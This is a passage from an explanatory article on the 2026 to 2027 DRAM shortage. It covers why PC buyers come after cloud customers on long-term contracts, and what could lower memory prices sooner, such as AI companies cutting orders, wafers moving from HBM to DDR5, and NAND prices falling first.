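Even if memory prices level off in late 2027, they would probably still be higher than the prices that made people angry in October 2026. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue of $1.15 trillion in 2027, or about $288 billion a quarter, compared with Counterpoint's estimate of nearly $200 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If manufacturers ship 20% more memory per quarter than they did then, the average gigabyte in 2027 would still cost about 20% more. This comparison is imperfect because the two firms may count revenue differently, and a larger share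 of expensive HBM would also raise the average.

### Why PC buyers are last in line

Makers of memory kits, such as Adata, buy chips from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron and mount them on circuit boards. They compete for those chips with cloud companies, which order far more and sign multi-year contracts. The chip manufacturers had settled much of their 2027 allocation by August, according to Han (2026) in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) expected the growing number of long-term agreements to worsen the imbalance in 2027.

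Another kit maker, Apacer, warned that DRAM supply could fall 70% in 2027 (Han, 2026, *Memory module maker Apacer warns 2027 DRAM supply could fall 70%*). The figure makes sense as a warning about the chips left over for companies like Apacer. It cannot refer to world output, since no manufacturer plans to shut most of its factories. If the warning comes true even partly, shops could have less to sell in 2027 while world production rises.

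Long-term contracts also protect cloud companies from some of the price increases. In July, TrendForce noted that several American cloud companies had signed agreements limiting how much manufacturers could charge them, 证券时报 reports. People buying memory for a home computer have no such protection and pay the current price for the remaining supply.

For this reason, the first new wafers may do little for PCs. Contract customers who have been getting half of what they ordered will want the rest before anything is left for the open market. PC buyers should see a clear improvement once the 2027 factories produce enough to satisfy those customers, probably in 2028 at the earliest and quite possibly in 2029. A return to summer 2025 prices would need more than that, probably a surplus like the one TrendForce expects in NAND.

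### What could help sooner

The shortage would ease fastest if AI companies bought less memory, since they can cancel an order in a day and a factory takes years to build. OpenAI could help by buying less, but the Chinese order cuts suggest that other buyers would soon take whatever it gave up. Prices would fall quickly only if several large buyers cut back together, for example because investors stopped paying for new data centres. Manufacturers would then cancel some of their expansion, as they have after earlier booms, so the low prices might not last.

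Manufacturers could also move wafers from HBM back to DDR5, which takes only months because the factories already exist. In the example above, moving 5 of the 20 HBM wafers would increase the supply of DDR5 by about 6% but reduce AI customers' supply of HBM by a quarter. High DDR5 prices encourage this switch because HBM has to sell for three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer. But the contracts that Samsung and SK Hynix have already signed for their HBM make the switch harder.

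Data centres are already saving a little memory. Since the first half of 2026, cloud companies and server makers have fitted some servers with 32 or 64 GB memory modules instead of 96 or 128 GB ones, according to TrendForce research that Swain cites. Any DDR5 that servers don't use could go into PCs. Sharing one copy of a model among more customers would also save HBM, although operators with unmet demand would probably use the freed memory to serve more people.

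For someone building a PC, the solid-state drive will probably be the first part to get cheaper. If TrendForce is right, NAND contract prices will start to slip in early 2027, perhaps a year or more before DRAM prices do.
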